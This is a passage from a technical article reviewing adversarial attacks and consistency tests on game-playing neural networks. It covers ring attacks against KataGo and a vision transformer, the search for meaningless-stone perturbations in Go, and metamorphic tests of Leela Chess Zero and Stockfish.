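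Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on later networks, training a new adversary for each. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before training on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
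| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The adversaries had trained for different lengths of time and against different opponents, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo became weaker against rings. The last two rows do show that each repair was narrow. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the December adversary's games to the training data, and that adversary's success at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%. But the adversary trained against the May 2024 network still won, using a larger, oblong ring.

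By then the share of self-play games that started from such positions had grown from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players found further kinds of ring, but that may still have been too little. Tseng and colleagues also tried far more adversarial training on the 2022 network, with 18% of the training games played against an adversary. They alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed in size, location and the stones enclosed, and the ninth still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained from an early version of the original that did not yet rely on rings, also learned a ring attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. One adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring, winning 91% of games at 512 visits.

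### A network that is not limited to its neighbours

To test directly whether convolution causes the error, Tseng and colleagues used a vision *transformer*, a type of network designed for images, which divides the board into patches of two points by two. In every layer, each patch can use information from any other patch, so the network doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour.

The transformer learned entirely from games it played against itself. KataGo's games would have been quicker to obtain, but the transformer might have learned KataGo's mistakes from them. The finished program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of compute, but still very strong. At 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professional players.

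Ring attacks also beat the vision transformer. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, shows that by move 56 he had laid out the stones that would end up inside the ring, and that after move 208 the program could no longer save the ring. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained under the same settings for comparison, so it was not exploiting a weakness unique to transformers.

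Tseng and colleagues also built a matched pair for the transformer, on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning in both positions. With the ring intact, the program estimated White's winning chance at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Unlike the published pairs for KataGo, this one includes a measured difference in the evaluation, and 78 percentage points is a very large difference for a single stone. But it is only one position, which they constructed and judged themselves, and they report no control edit. More search also helped here, lowering the estimate with the ring intact to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

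Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks "are not the cause of the cyclic vulnerability". Their result supports only the narrower claim that convolution is not *necessary* for it. Convolution could still be the cause in KataGo if the transformer fails for a different reason, and it could make the weakness worse in networks that use it. Their data give slight evidence for the second possibility, because the small convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Wu's hypothesis also did not predict that a transformer would be safe. In 2023, before anyone had tried one, he wrote that he had no idea whether it would do better.

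The experiment also doesn't rule out the running count. A transformer can look across the whole board, but it still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and following the stones from one to the next is a natural way to do so. It could therefore learn the same faulty method even though its architecture doesn't force it to. The experiment doesn't weaken the claim about rarity either, because the transformer's training games included none of the special starting positions that KataGo uses. Large rings were presumably as rare in its training as they had once been in KataGo's.

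Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the common factor among the vulnerable programs. Playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, and if it evaluates a doomed ring as safe for both sides, neither side will try to capture it. This is close to Wu's point about rarity, but it adds a reason why the rarity persists.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that the transformer, which had only sixteen layers, would cope better if it were slightly deeper. If a lack of depth were the problem, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to process, yet its adversary still beat it on 13 by 13 boards. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. They also cite another group's network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It handled a set of ring positions better than a purely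 convolutional network but still made mistakes.

Changing the convolution has not given a clearer answer. In an online discussion, a member of the team said that they had trained convolutional networks whose steps reach beyond immediate neighbours, and that the problem did not improve. But those networks were trained on old KataGo games, so they may have learned the mistake from them.

### The state of the weakness in 2026

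The May 2024 network is the newest for which Tseng and colleagues give results. KataGo began releasing a larger, stronger design that same month, but they left it out because their software would have needed extra work to run it. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks evaluate rings, with either matched pairs or new adversaries. KataGo's software can now also run transformers, according to a 2026 forum comment. A transformer trained on KataGo's current mix of games, which includes ring positions, would combine two partial remedies that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately.

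Nobody appears to have traced the mechanism inside a network either. The comparison of activations found channels that respond when a ring breaks, but did not identify a liberty count. In 2023 a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network said that a group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. To confirm Wu's account, someone would have to find the activations that carry the liberty total and show that the total settles for an open group but keeps growing from layer to layer for a ring. They could then replace it with the correct total and see whether the network stops rating the ring as safe.

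## Adding one or two stones that should not matter in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a program to search for mistakes without a particular weakness in mind. The program took positions from real games, added one or two stones that should not matter, and looked for cases in which a network's judgement changed anyway. It found at least one such case in most of the games it tried. The paper appeared shortly before the one that tested KataGo on rings, in which the researchers already suspected that the ring was the problem and edited a few positions by hand.

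One case came from a game that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played against itself. Black could kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo chose that move. The testing program then added stones at B19 and P1, both at least ten points away from E1. According to Lan and colleagues, neither stone changes who is winning or what Black should do. KataGo, searching with 50 visits, now played at E11, which saved four black stones but gave up much more territory. Its policy now gave E1 so little probability that 50 visits were not enough to find out how good the move was.

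### What makes a stone meaningless

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but any change to a Go board is visible. Lan and colleagues therefore needed a different idea of a small edit, and they set three conditions. First, the edited position may differ from the original by only a few added stones, at most two in their experiments. Second, the two positions must be equivalent, and a much weaker player must be able to confirm this. Third, the program under test must judge the original correctly and the edited position wrongly, and the weaker player must be able to recognise the error.

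They call the weaker player the *verifier*. Without a verifier, an "error" might be only a disagreement between two programs that no person can settle. But people cannot look through hundreds of thousands of positions, so a strong program, the *examiner* (KataGo at 800 visits per position), served as the reference judge during the search. People checked a sample of the results afterwards.

Write V(x) for the examiner's estimate of the winning chance of the player to move, and v(x) for the estimate of the program under test. Both run from 0 to 1 here, not from −1 to 1. Lan and colleagues define a stone as *meaningless* if adding it has the same effect on the win rate as passing, within a tolerance η_eq of 0.1:

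|V(x) − V(x with the stone added)| ≤ 0.1.

The edited position must have the same player to move as the original, so a one-stone edit also includes a pass by the other side. A two-stone edit adds one black stone and one white stone. Each stone must be meaningless on its own, and the two together must also leave V within 0.1 of its original value.

This definition concerns the chance of winning, not the number of points. In one published example, the added stone can capture an enemy stone and gains a little, but not enough to affect the win rate. The tolerance also allows an edit that lowers V from 0.55 to 0.45, which changes which player is favoured. That shift is small compared with the errors the program searched for, which had to be at least 0.5.

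KataGo's network estimates which side will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The program considered only points in settled territory, where this estimate was above 0.8 or below −0.8. A stone on such a point usually wastes a turn, and a person can see this quickly.

### A hint for the examiner

When the program under test is KataGo itself, the examiner may make the same mistake on the edited position. Lan and colleagues therefore gave the examiner a hint. They took its best move in the original position, played that move in the edited position, and had the examiner evaluate the result. If m is that move, the corrected estimate is

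V(x′) = max[V₀(x′), 1 − V₀(x′ after m)],

where V₀ is the examiner's estimate without the hint. The subtraction is necessary because the other player is to move after m.

Suppose the examiner gives Black a 35% chance in the edited position because its search missed E1. After Black plays E1, the examiner gives White an 8% chance. Black's chance in the edited position is therefore at least 92%, and the examiner uses that figure. The hint can only raise an estimate, so it does not help when the examiner overrates the edited position. But then the examiner's estimates for the two positions will usually differ by more than 0.1, so the program discards the pair and misses a possible error rather than reporting a false one.

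Even a very strong program can be a poor substitute for proof. *Analysing KataGo* (2024), which compares KataGo with an exact solver, gives an example from Awari, a board game for which researchers have computed perfect play. People had assumed that the two best Awari programs were almost perfect, but the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. The checks by human players therefore matter here, although those players are far weaker than the examiner.

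### What counts as an error

Lan and colleagues tested the value and the policy separately. For the value, the program under test had to be within 0.15 of the examiner on the original position and wrong by at least η_adv, usually 0.5 or 0.7, on the edited one.

The policy needs a different test, because a position may have several good moves and switching between them is not a mistake. The examiner estimated how much each chosen move would lower the winning chance. The network's top move in the original position could lower it by at most 0.15, while its top move in the edited position had to lower it by at least η_adv.

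Two further requirements helped the human verifiers. The network's original move had to remain good after the edit, and its new move had to be bad in the original position too. A verifier could then compare the two moves, which is much easier than judging a single move in a complicated position.

### How the program found the errors

A game of about 300 moves yielded, on average, about 600,000 edited positions to test, even after the program removed the unsuitable ones. Each judgement by the examiner takes 800 visits, so running it on every position would have been far too slow, and the program saved time in two ways.

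The program worked backwards from the end of the game. If a stone gains something after move 200, it probably also gains something after move 199, when the same point was still open. So once the examiner had found that a stone mattered, the program rarely had to run it in full on the same stone at earlier positions. Lan and colleagues prove that this shortcut is valid if the order of the moves makes no difference, the next move of the game was the best one with or without the extra stone, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. These conditions usually hold in Go, but there are exceptions. For example, players can ruin their own group by filling its eye. The published procedure allows for exceptions by making a quick estimate at each position and running the full examiner when that estimate contradicts the earlier result.

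At each position, the program first checked that the network judged the original correctly. It then listed the meaningless stones, ran the network under test on the edited positions, and applied a screen before using the examiner again. For the value, an edit succeeds only if

|v(x′) − V(x′)| ≥ η_adv and |V(x) − V(x′)| ≤ η_eq.

The network must be far from the examiner's estimate for the edited position, and that estimate must be close to the one for the original. The network must therefore also be fairly far from the examiner's estimate for the original:

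|v(x′) − V(x)| ≥ |v(x′) − V(x′)| − |V(x) − V(x′)| ≥ η_adv − η_eq.

The examiner had already computed V(x), so this check needed only one run of the network under test. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1, the difference has to be at least 0.6. If the examiner gives the original position 0.9, for instance, an edit passes the screen only if it brings the network's value down to 0.3 or lower. Every successful edit satisfies the inequality, so the screen loses none. It discarded more than 99% of the candidates, and the examiner checked the rest.

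In the search for errors in KataGo's value with a threshold of 0.7, the program ran KataGo's network 44,638 times per game on average and the examiner 299 times. At 800 visits per examiner judgement, the two together used about 284,000 network evaluations per game. Running the examiner on all 44,638 positions would have taken 35.7 million, about 125 times as many.

### How often the search succeeded

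Lan and colleagues attacked four programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. They used 99 games from five sources: AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, its games against AlphaGo Master (another DeepMind program), Master's games against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments. The table gives the share of games in which the attack found at least one error of 0.7 or more when the program under test did not search. The attack tried two stones only after one had failed, so the figures for two stones appear to include the games in which one was enough.

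| Program under test | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 86% | 94% | 55% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 70% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 65% | 87% | 77% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 75% | 89% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised all the two-stone rates to at least 92%. With a threshold of 0.9 on KataGo, adding two stones still caused an error that large in 62% of games for the value and 48% for the policy. An error of that size means the network rated a nearly certain win as a nearly certain loss, or the reverse.

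A game counted as a success if just one of hundreds of thousands of possible edits worked. More than 99% of the edits failed at the screen, so a meaningless stone chosen at random would very rarely cause an error this large in KataGo. The success rates also don't show how many attempts each network required. Finding an error in CGI's value took an average of 45 network evaluations per game, about a thousandth of the number for KataGo.

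The rejected edits could have served as control edits, but Lan and colleagues report only whether the search succeeded. They also did not choose a target feature, so a successful edit does not show whether the network responded to the stone's location, its colour, or the liberties it took from its neighbours.

KataGo is by far the strongest of the four programs, and its policy was the hardest to mislead, but Leela Zero's value estimates held up better than KataGo's against both kinds of edit. The comparison probably favours KataGo slightly, because a mistake does not count if the examiner also makes it, and the examiner runs on a KataGo network, so it is more likely to share KataGo's mistakes than those of the other programs.

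The choice of games also affected the results. Success rates were lowest in Master's games against human champions, all of which Master won. With one stone, they averaged 60% for the value and 51% for the policy across the four programs. Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are easier to judge because the winner is obvious. To test this, they had KataGo at 800 visits play against a weaker KataGo network with varying amounts of search. When the weaker side had only 5 visits, adding one stone did not mislead the policy in any of the 20 games, and success rates rose as the weaker side searched more. A rate of 94% therefore partly reflects how close the games were, since a single wrong judgement can reverse the expected result of a close game.

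The restriction to settled territory made the search harder. Without it, two stones misled KataGo's policy in every game of the four collections tested, compared with 80% to 100% of the games in each collection when it applied.

### What a little search corrects

Lan and colleagues measured the effect of search by attacking KataGo in 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, with the lower threshold of 0.5. A search of one visit is the same as using the network alone.

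| KataGo's visits | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract states that two meaningless stones made KataGo play a losing move in 58% of these games at 50 visits. The table gives 58% for the value and 68% for losing moves. These percentages represent 11 and 13 of 19 games, so the mix-up changes little. The small sample is a bigger limitation, because 13 successes in 19 games are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 85%.

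Lan and colleagues conclude that a very small search can make the choice of move even less reliable than the network alone, because the one-stone rate for the policy rises from 84% at one visit to 100% at five. That rise is a difference of only three games, and the fall between 25 and 50 visits, from 15 games to 4, is much clearer.

Fifty visits is a small search for KataGo. Lan and colleagues defend the choice by noting that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, already played at a superhuman level with 50. They show one error at 100 visits but give no success rates above 50, whereas the ring attack still worked at ten million. It is therefore an open question whether meaningless stones can mislead KataGo at the settings people use for serious play.

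### Could people recognise the errors?

Lan and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. These ranks range from a solid club player to someone well above that level. The amateurs saw the original board and the added stones, and quickly accepted 90% of the edits as meaningless. They accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion.

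They then looked at the network's new moves and recognised all of those played without search as mistakes that turned a win into a loss, but only 70% of those played with search. Search tends to avoid plainly bad moves, so the remaining errors are harder for a person to see. In one example, White has to save a group but plays elsewhere, and the loss of the group becomes clear only after a long sequence of moves.

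The abstract reports that 90% of the examples led to an obviously inferior move. The body of the paper instead gives 90% as the share of edits that the amateurs quickly accepted as meaningless, and gives 100% and 70% as the figures for bad moves.

This check was needed because a program that searches hundreds of thousands of positions for disagreements with the examiner will also collect cases in which the examiner is wrong. The 100% figure is good evidence that this rarely happened when the network played alone. For play with search, the 30% that the amateurs could not confirm may be subtle mistakes by KataGo or mistakes by the examiner. The check would have been stronger with decoys, pairs in which the network's second move was as good as its first. The paper mentions none, and the amateurs saw both moves together, so they may have expected the second move to be bad.

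There were no human experts in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, so Lan and colleagues used an older kind of search program as the verifier. The network under test had beaten this program in all 1,000 games between them. Still, in 10 of 20 games, the researchers found an edited position in which the network made a serious mistake that the program could confirm.

### The stones also change the move history

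Adding one or two stones also changes which moves appear to be the most recent. The inputs to KataGo's original network include the locations of the last five moves and whether any of them was a pass (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). After a two-stone edit, the two most recent moves in that list are pointless, and two real moves drop out. After a one-stone edit, the most recent moves are a pointless stone and a pass.

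In Go, the order of earlier moves should not affect the judgement of a position, except under the *ko* rules, which forbid certain repetitions. But in ordinary games the order is a useful clue, because strong players usually play where something is at stake, and the best reply is often close by. A network trained on such games can learn to favour moves near the latest one, and a pointless stone in a far corner then leads it to favour moves in the wrong place.

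Lan and colleagues noticed this themselves. In the example with E1 and E11, KataGo's network chose E1 even without search once the history showed White's move at E3 as the latest. To try to fix this, they ran the network a second time on each position, with the same stones but a different move order, so that earlier moves became the latest. They then averaged the two policies. In the same 19 games, the success rate of one-stone edits against the policy fell from 84% to 58%, and that of two-stone edits from 100% to 89%.

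The fall from 16 games to 11 suggests that history contributes to many of the errors, but it does not measure how much. Half of the averaged policy still comes from the misleading order, so some of the remaining errors may also be due to history. But averaging almost any two slightly different evaluations can remove some errors, even if they differ for reasons unrelated to history. A control could average the original policy with one from a mirrored board, keeping the order of moves the same.

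A third position would separate the two causes more cleanly. Let x″ have the same stones as x′, but with the added stones placed more than five moves back in the record, so that the latest five moves are the same as in x. The total change in the network's value is then

v(x′) − v(x) = [v(x″) − v(x)] + [v(x′) − v(x″)].

The first bracket is the effect of the stones and the second is the effect of the history. The same comparison would work for the probability the policy gives the correct move. Lan and colleagues had nearly everything needed for this comparison, but report only the averaged policy and nothing similar for the value.

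KataGo now has a setting that would make such a test easy. According to the sample configuration file *gtp_example.cfg*, the setting stops "bad or bogus move sequences" before the current position from affecting KataGo's choice of move. The file recommends it for positions that KataGo "did not choose the moves to reach", which include positions with added stones. The setting is on by default when KataGo analyses a game and off when it plays.

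An experimenter would have to hide the move history in both positions of a pair, because hiding it also changes the input. Cooke's *How Leela uses history planes* (2018) describes a chess position in which Leela Chess Zero, given only the pieces, pushed a pawn and allowed a pin that lost its queen. Given the same pieces and the preceding moves, it detected the pin and castled.

### Does an unrealistic history matter?

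Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic, because the history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. This is true of every edit, because one of the two added stones belongs to the player to move, and if only one stone is added, that player has either placed it or passed. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own adversary could only place stones or pass in the normal way.

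Lan and colleagues argue that a program with a general understanding of Go should be able to take over a game at any legal position, as a human player can. In an earlier version of their paper, they ask whether these programs learn "general basic knowledge that can be applied to any legal state", and they hope that their method will serve as a benchmark for this. They concede that they cannot steer a real game towards the positions they found. But they argue that the adversary Wang and colleagues first published is unrealistic too, because it won only under scoring rules that count uncaptured dead stones. That criticism does not apply to the later adversary, which captured rings.

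The objection is strong if the question is whether an opponent can beat KataGo, since no opponent can make KataGo waste a turn. It is much weaker if the question is whether KataGo evaluates other people's games reliably. Amateurs often waste turns, and Wu wrote that he varied the training games partly to make KataGo a better tool for analysing amateur play. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo also tried an alternative move, and in 5% of those cases it picked the move at random. Such random moves therefore occurred at about one position in 800, and two in a row must have been much rarer. The edited histories were unusual for KataGo, but not entirely unlike what it saw in training.

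Even someone who accepts any legal position as a fair test, however unrealistic, still needs to know whether the network failed because of the added stones or because of the order in which they appeared.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on Go networks from 2025 or 2026. KataGo has also changed since Lan and colleagues tested it, and its *Releases* page records a new network architecture in the 1.12 series. The closest recent work has other aims. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) adds random stones to measure how tense a position is, not to find mistakes. *TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on 300 Go problems about whether a group lives or dies. It rotates the board, reflects it or swaps the colours to check whether the answers stay consistent.

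## Rotated boards, swapped colours and forced moves: consistency tests of chess engines

The search for meaningless stones relied on KataGo to confirm that each edit was harmless, and KataGo can be wrong. Some edits to a chess position are harmless under the rules, so no engine has to confirm them. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board by 90 degrees does not change the result with perfect play. An engine that rates the original as a win and the rotated position as a draw has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which rating is wrong.

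Fluri and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 on Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine. Both engines passed most of the time but occasionally gave badly inconsistent results. The failure rates are hard to interpret because Leela can hardly fail one of the tests, and many of Stockfish's failures come from its search.

### What a contradiction proves

Software engineers call the lack of a known right answer the *oracle problem*. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, is one way to deal with it. Chen lists search engines, compilers and deep learning programs among its applications.

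Fluri and colleagues state the idea in a general form. Let P be a relation between inputs that a person can check, and let Q be a relation between the true answers y₁, y₂ and so on, which may be unknown. A consistency rule then has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …).

Suppose correct outputs must satisfy a condition Q whenever the inputs satisfy a condition P. If the inputs satisfy P but the evaluator's outputs do not satisfy Q, at least one output is wrong. For a turned board, P is "x₂ is x₁ after a quarter turn" and Q is "the two values are equal". Q can also be an inequality. For example, the probability that Argentina wins the World Cup cannot exceed the probability that it gets through the group stage.

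The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If two positions x and x′ have the same true value y, then

|f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − y| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)|,

so at least one output is off by half the difference or more. If an engine rates a position at 0.7 and the turned version at −0.1, one of these ratings is wrong by at least 0.4.

A small difference, such as ratings of 0.30 and 0.36 for equivalent positions, shows that something irrelevant affects Leela's estimate, but it does not show a blunder. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so its true value is 1, 0 or −1, and a rating of 0.3 would be wrong even if both positions received it. Leela's ratings estimate the expected result, and they can be useful without being exact.

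Fluri and colleagues mainly chose rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real fault. They accept that this misses other faults. For example, an engine passes the test if it misjudges both positions in a pair by the same amount.

### The relations and when they hold

Rotating or reflecting the board does not change how kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights move. But pawns move in only one direction, and castling requires the king and rook to be on their starting squares. Fluri and colleagues therefore used only positions without pawns or castling rights, where all three rotations and four reflections are valid. A left-right reflection does not change the direction pawns move, so it is also valid for positions with pawns, as long as neither side can still castle.

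The colour swap works for any position. Every piece changes colour, the board is flipped top to bottom, and the turn to move and the castling rights switch sides. The player to move then has the same prospects as before. Leela scores a position from the perspective of the player to move, so its value should stay the same. Stockfish's centipawn score is positive when White is ahead, so it should change sign.

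Sometimes a player has only one legal move, usually because the king is in check. Playing that move cannot affect the result, since the player had no choice. If x is the position before the move and x′ is the position after it, a consistent engine satisfies f(x′) = −f(x), where the sign changes because the other player is now to move.

The fourth relation applies the same equation to the move the engine considers best. An engine's score is supposed to assume the best play by both sides, so playing the best move should not change it much. It may change a little, because the estimate has to reach the result by the end of the game. If a position rated 0 ends in a win N half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn), the rating must move by 1/N per half-move on average. With 20 half-moves left, that is 0.05. Fluri and colleagues do not count such small shifts as failures, but they report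 how many differences exceed 0.05. Some of those may be legitimate, though a shift of 0.5 in a middlegame position is much harder to justify.

### Leela's results

Leela searched each position with 400 visits, enough for superhuman play. Fluri and colleagues configured it to produce practically the same result on repeated runs of the same position, so chance cannot explain the differences within a pair. For three relations they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Rotation and reflection require positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, giving each side the same four pieces.

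| Relation | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| The engine's own best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| The only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Rotation and reflection caused about 180 differences of 0.5 in Leela's evaluations, which is half the gap between a level game and a certain win on its scale. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chance at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now play for mate. The test exposed this blunder without using a stronger engine.

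The rates for different relations are not directly comparable. For rotation and reflection, Fluri and colleagues applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference, whereas in the other tests they made one comparison per position. If they compared each transformed board with the original, the average failure rate per comparison could be as low as 2.9% (20.2% divided by seven). The random positions were also unlike those in Leela's training games, which may partly explain the higher rate.

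Each random position had eight pieces. The largest endgame tables give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, so a test on seven-piece positions could have shown which of two conflicting ratings was wrong.

Some positions may fail the only-legal-move test even when the network makes no mistake. Fluri and colleagues define the score of a position as the score of its best move, and Leela's search scores a move by averaging the values it finds after that move. Suppose a forced move leads to a position in which the opponent has one good reply, worth 0.50 to the opponent, and several poor ones, worth 0.10 on average. If 80% of the visits go to the good reply and 20% to the poor ones, the forced move scores −0.42 (the average with its sign reversed). The position after the move scores 0.50, the value of the good reply alone. The scores differ in size by 0.08, which exceeds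 the lower threshold, although the search found the same values both times.

### More search and a better search for failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the best-move test with different amounts of search.

| Visits | Differ by over 0.05 | Differ by over 0.25 | Differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

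The first hundred visits removed nearly all of the large contradictions, but small ones were more persistent. Eight times as much search, from 400 visits to 3,200, made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. If the trend at the 0.05 threshold continued, making failures ten times rarer would take almost 80 times as much search. These figures cover only the best-move relation, so they do not show how quickly search corrects rotation failures.

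Large failures are so rare that random positions are an inefficient way to find them. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random positions and keeps those whose score changes most after a half turn of the board. It then creates new positions by exchanging pieces between these boards and making small random changes, and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting again. They compared the algorithm with random search, using 50,000 positions for each method and 1,600 visits per position.

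Fluri and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. That figure comes from the first of three runs and counts only differences above 0.75, which occurred in 0.09% of the algorithm's positions and 0.01% of the random ones. In the second run, the algorithm's rate was 0.2%, about twenty times the random rate. These multiples are imprecise because the random rate is based on only five positions out of 50,000. Some of the algorithm's failures are also probably closely related, because it breeds new boards from those that have already failed.

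At the 0.05 threshold, the genetic algorithm found fewer failures than random search (about 9% against 15%). This is not surprising, because it was looking for large differences. It also tested only the half turn. If the random search recorded the largest difference across all seven transformations, as in the main test, it had more chances to find a failure in each position, and the comparison understates the genetic algorithm's advantage.

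### Why swapping colours hardly affects Leela

Leela's network receives almost the same input before and after a colour swap, which is probably why colour-swap failures are so rare. *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess* (Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave) describes the standard input format as 112 grids of eight by eight numbers. The first six show the pieces of the player to move and the next six show the opponent's, whichever colour each side has. lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, also flips the board when Black is to move. Balaz (2020) asked about this on the project's forum, in *Input planes for neural network*, and a member confirmed that Leela's networks always learn from White's perspective.

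After a colour swap, the player to move has the same pieces on the same input squares as before. According to lczerolens, one grid still marks whether Black is to move. Without that grid, the two inputs would be identical, and even a network with random weights would pass the test on every position.

The search probably also runs the same way after a colour swap. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes a "color agnostic" board, which stores "own" and "opponent" pieces and records separately whether the colours are flipped. The program is therefore unlikely to consider the moves in a different order after a swap. The few remaining failures may occur because the grid that marks Black's turn changes a close choice early in the search.

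According to the developer documentation of Leela Chess Zero, each network file specifies its own input format, so the network tested in 2023 may have used a variant. If that variant also showed the board from the mover's side, we would expect a failure rate of 0.4%.

Leela's low failure rate here is therefore no evidence that its network learned to treat White and Black alike, because the programmers built that property into the input. They could do the same for rotation by turning every board without pawns to a standard orientation before the network evaluates it. The network would then give all eight versions of a position the same score, right or wrong, so failures would almost disappear without the network having learned any more about chess.

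An experimenter can detect this problem before the test by comparing the network's inputs for the two positions. If the inputs are identical, the test cannot reveal anything about the network, but it can still catch programming errors, such as code that flips the pieces but not the castling rights.

Introducing faults on purpose is another way to find out what a test can detect. In *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020) altered parts of a chess program's code and checked whether their metamorphic relations detected the faults. If the same were done with Leela, the colour swap would miss nearly all damage to the network's weights.

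### Stockfish contradicts itself more often

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 both with its neural network and with its older evaluation function, hand-written by chess experts. Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela but spends much less time on each. To match Leela's strength at 400 visits, it needed about 81,000 positions with the network and 4.1 million with the hand-written function. They also ran the hand-written version with only 81,000 positions, which made it much weaker. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of differences over 0.05 and the second is the share over 0.5.

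| Relation | Network, 81,000 | Hand-written, 4.1 million | Hand-written, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's own best move | 25.6% / 1.1% | 17.0% / 0.2% | 23.2% / 1.2% |
| Colour swap | 25.0% / 0.9% | 16.4% / 0.2% | 25.8% / 1.0% |
| The only legal move | 11.1% / 0.8% | 15.6% / 0.4% | 25.0% / 1.9% |
| Rotation and reflection | 7.5% / 1.8% | 3.7% / 0.4% | 25.9% / 6.9% |

Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's centipawn scores to Leela's scale, but Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as a win is likely enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced mate. This inflates some of the differences measured for Stockfish, so these rates do not show that it is less consistent than Leela overall.

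The contrast in colour swaps, 25.0% for Stockfish with its network and 0.4% for Leela, is too large to dismiss in this way. Stockfish's first network, from 2020, also used the mover's point of view, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki it rotated the board by a half turn for Black instead of flipping it. White's king on e1 then corresponded to a black king on d8, although Black's king starts on e8, so the network could receive different inputs for two equivalent positions. In the forum thread *NNUE flip vs rotate in Minic/Igel/Rubichess/etc*, Birchfield traces the rotation to the code's origin in shogi, where a half turn is the correct symmetry.

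The old rotation probably does not explain the results for version 15.1. Stockfish had adopted a new network design in 2021, and the hand-written function failed the colour-swap test just as often (25.8%) when it examined the same number of positions. The search is a more likely cause, because both versions use it.

Fluri and colleagues take the comparison as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation function. Their figures support this for colour swaps but not for rotation. With 81,000 positions, Stockfish failed the rotation test 7.5% of the time with the network and 25.9% with the hand-written function, so evaluation quality clearly mattered there.

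### An earlier test of Stockfish and its replication

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, had already applied similar relations to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They used the colour swap, reflections and the engine's own best move, and added a directional test in which replacing a weaker piece, such as a rook, with a queen should not lower that side's score. This rule has rare exceptions, because a queen can cause a draw by stalemate where a rook would not. They found notable deviations for every relation, though Stockfish seldom violated the queen rule. They also showed that their tool could test Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

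Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and questioned its conclusions. The original team had searched only 10 half-moves deep and included random positions, endgames and checkmate puzzles. Four titled players told Martin and colleagues that depth 10 is too shallow for any purpose, and those who analyse on their own computers prefer about 30.

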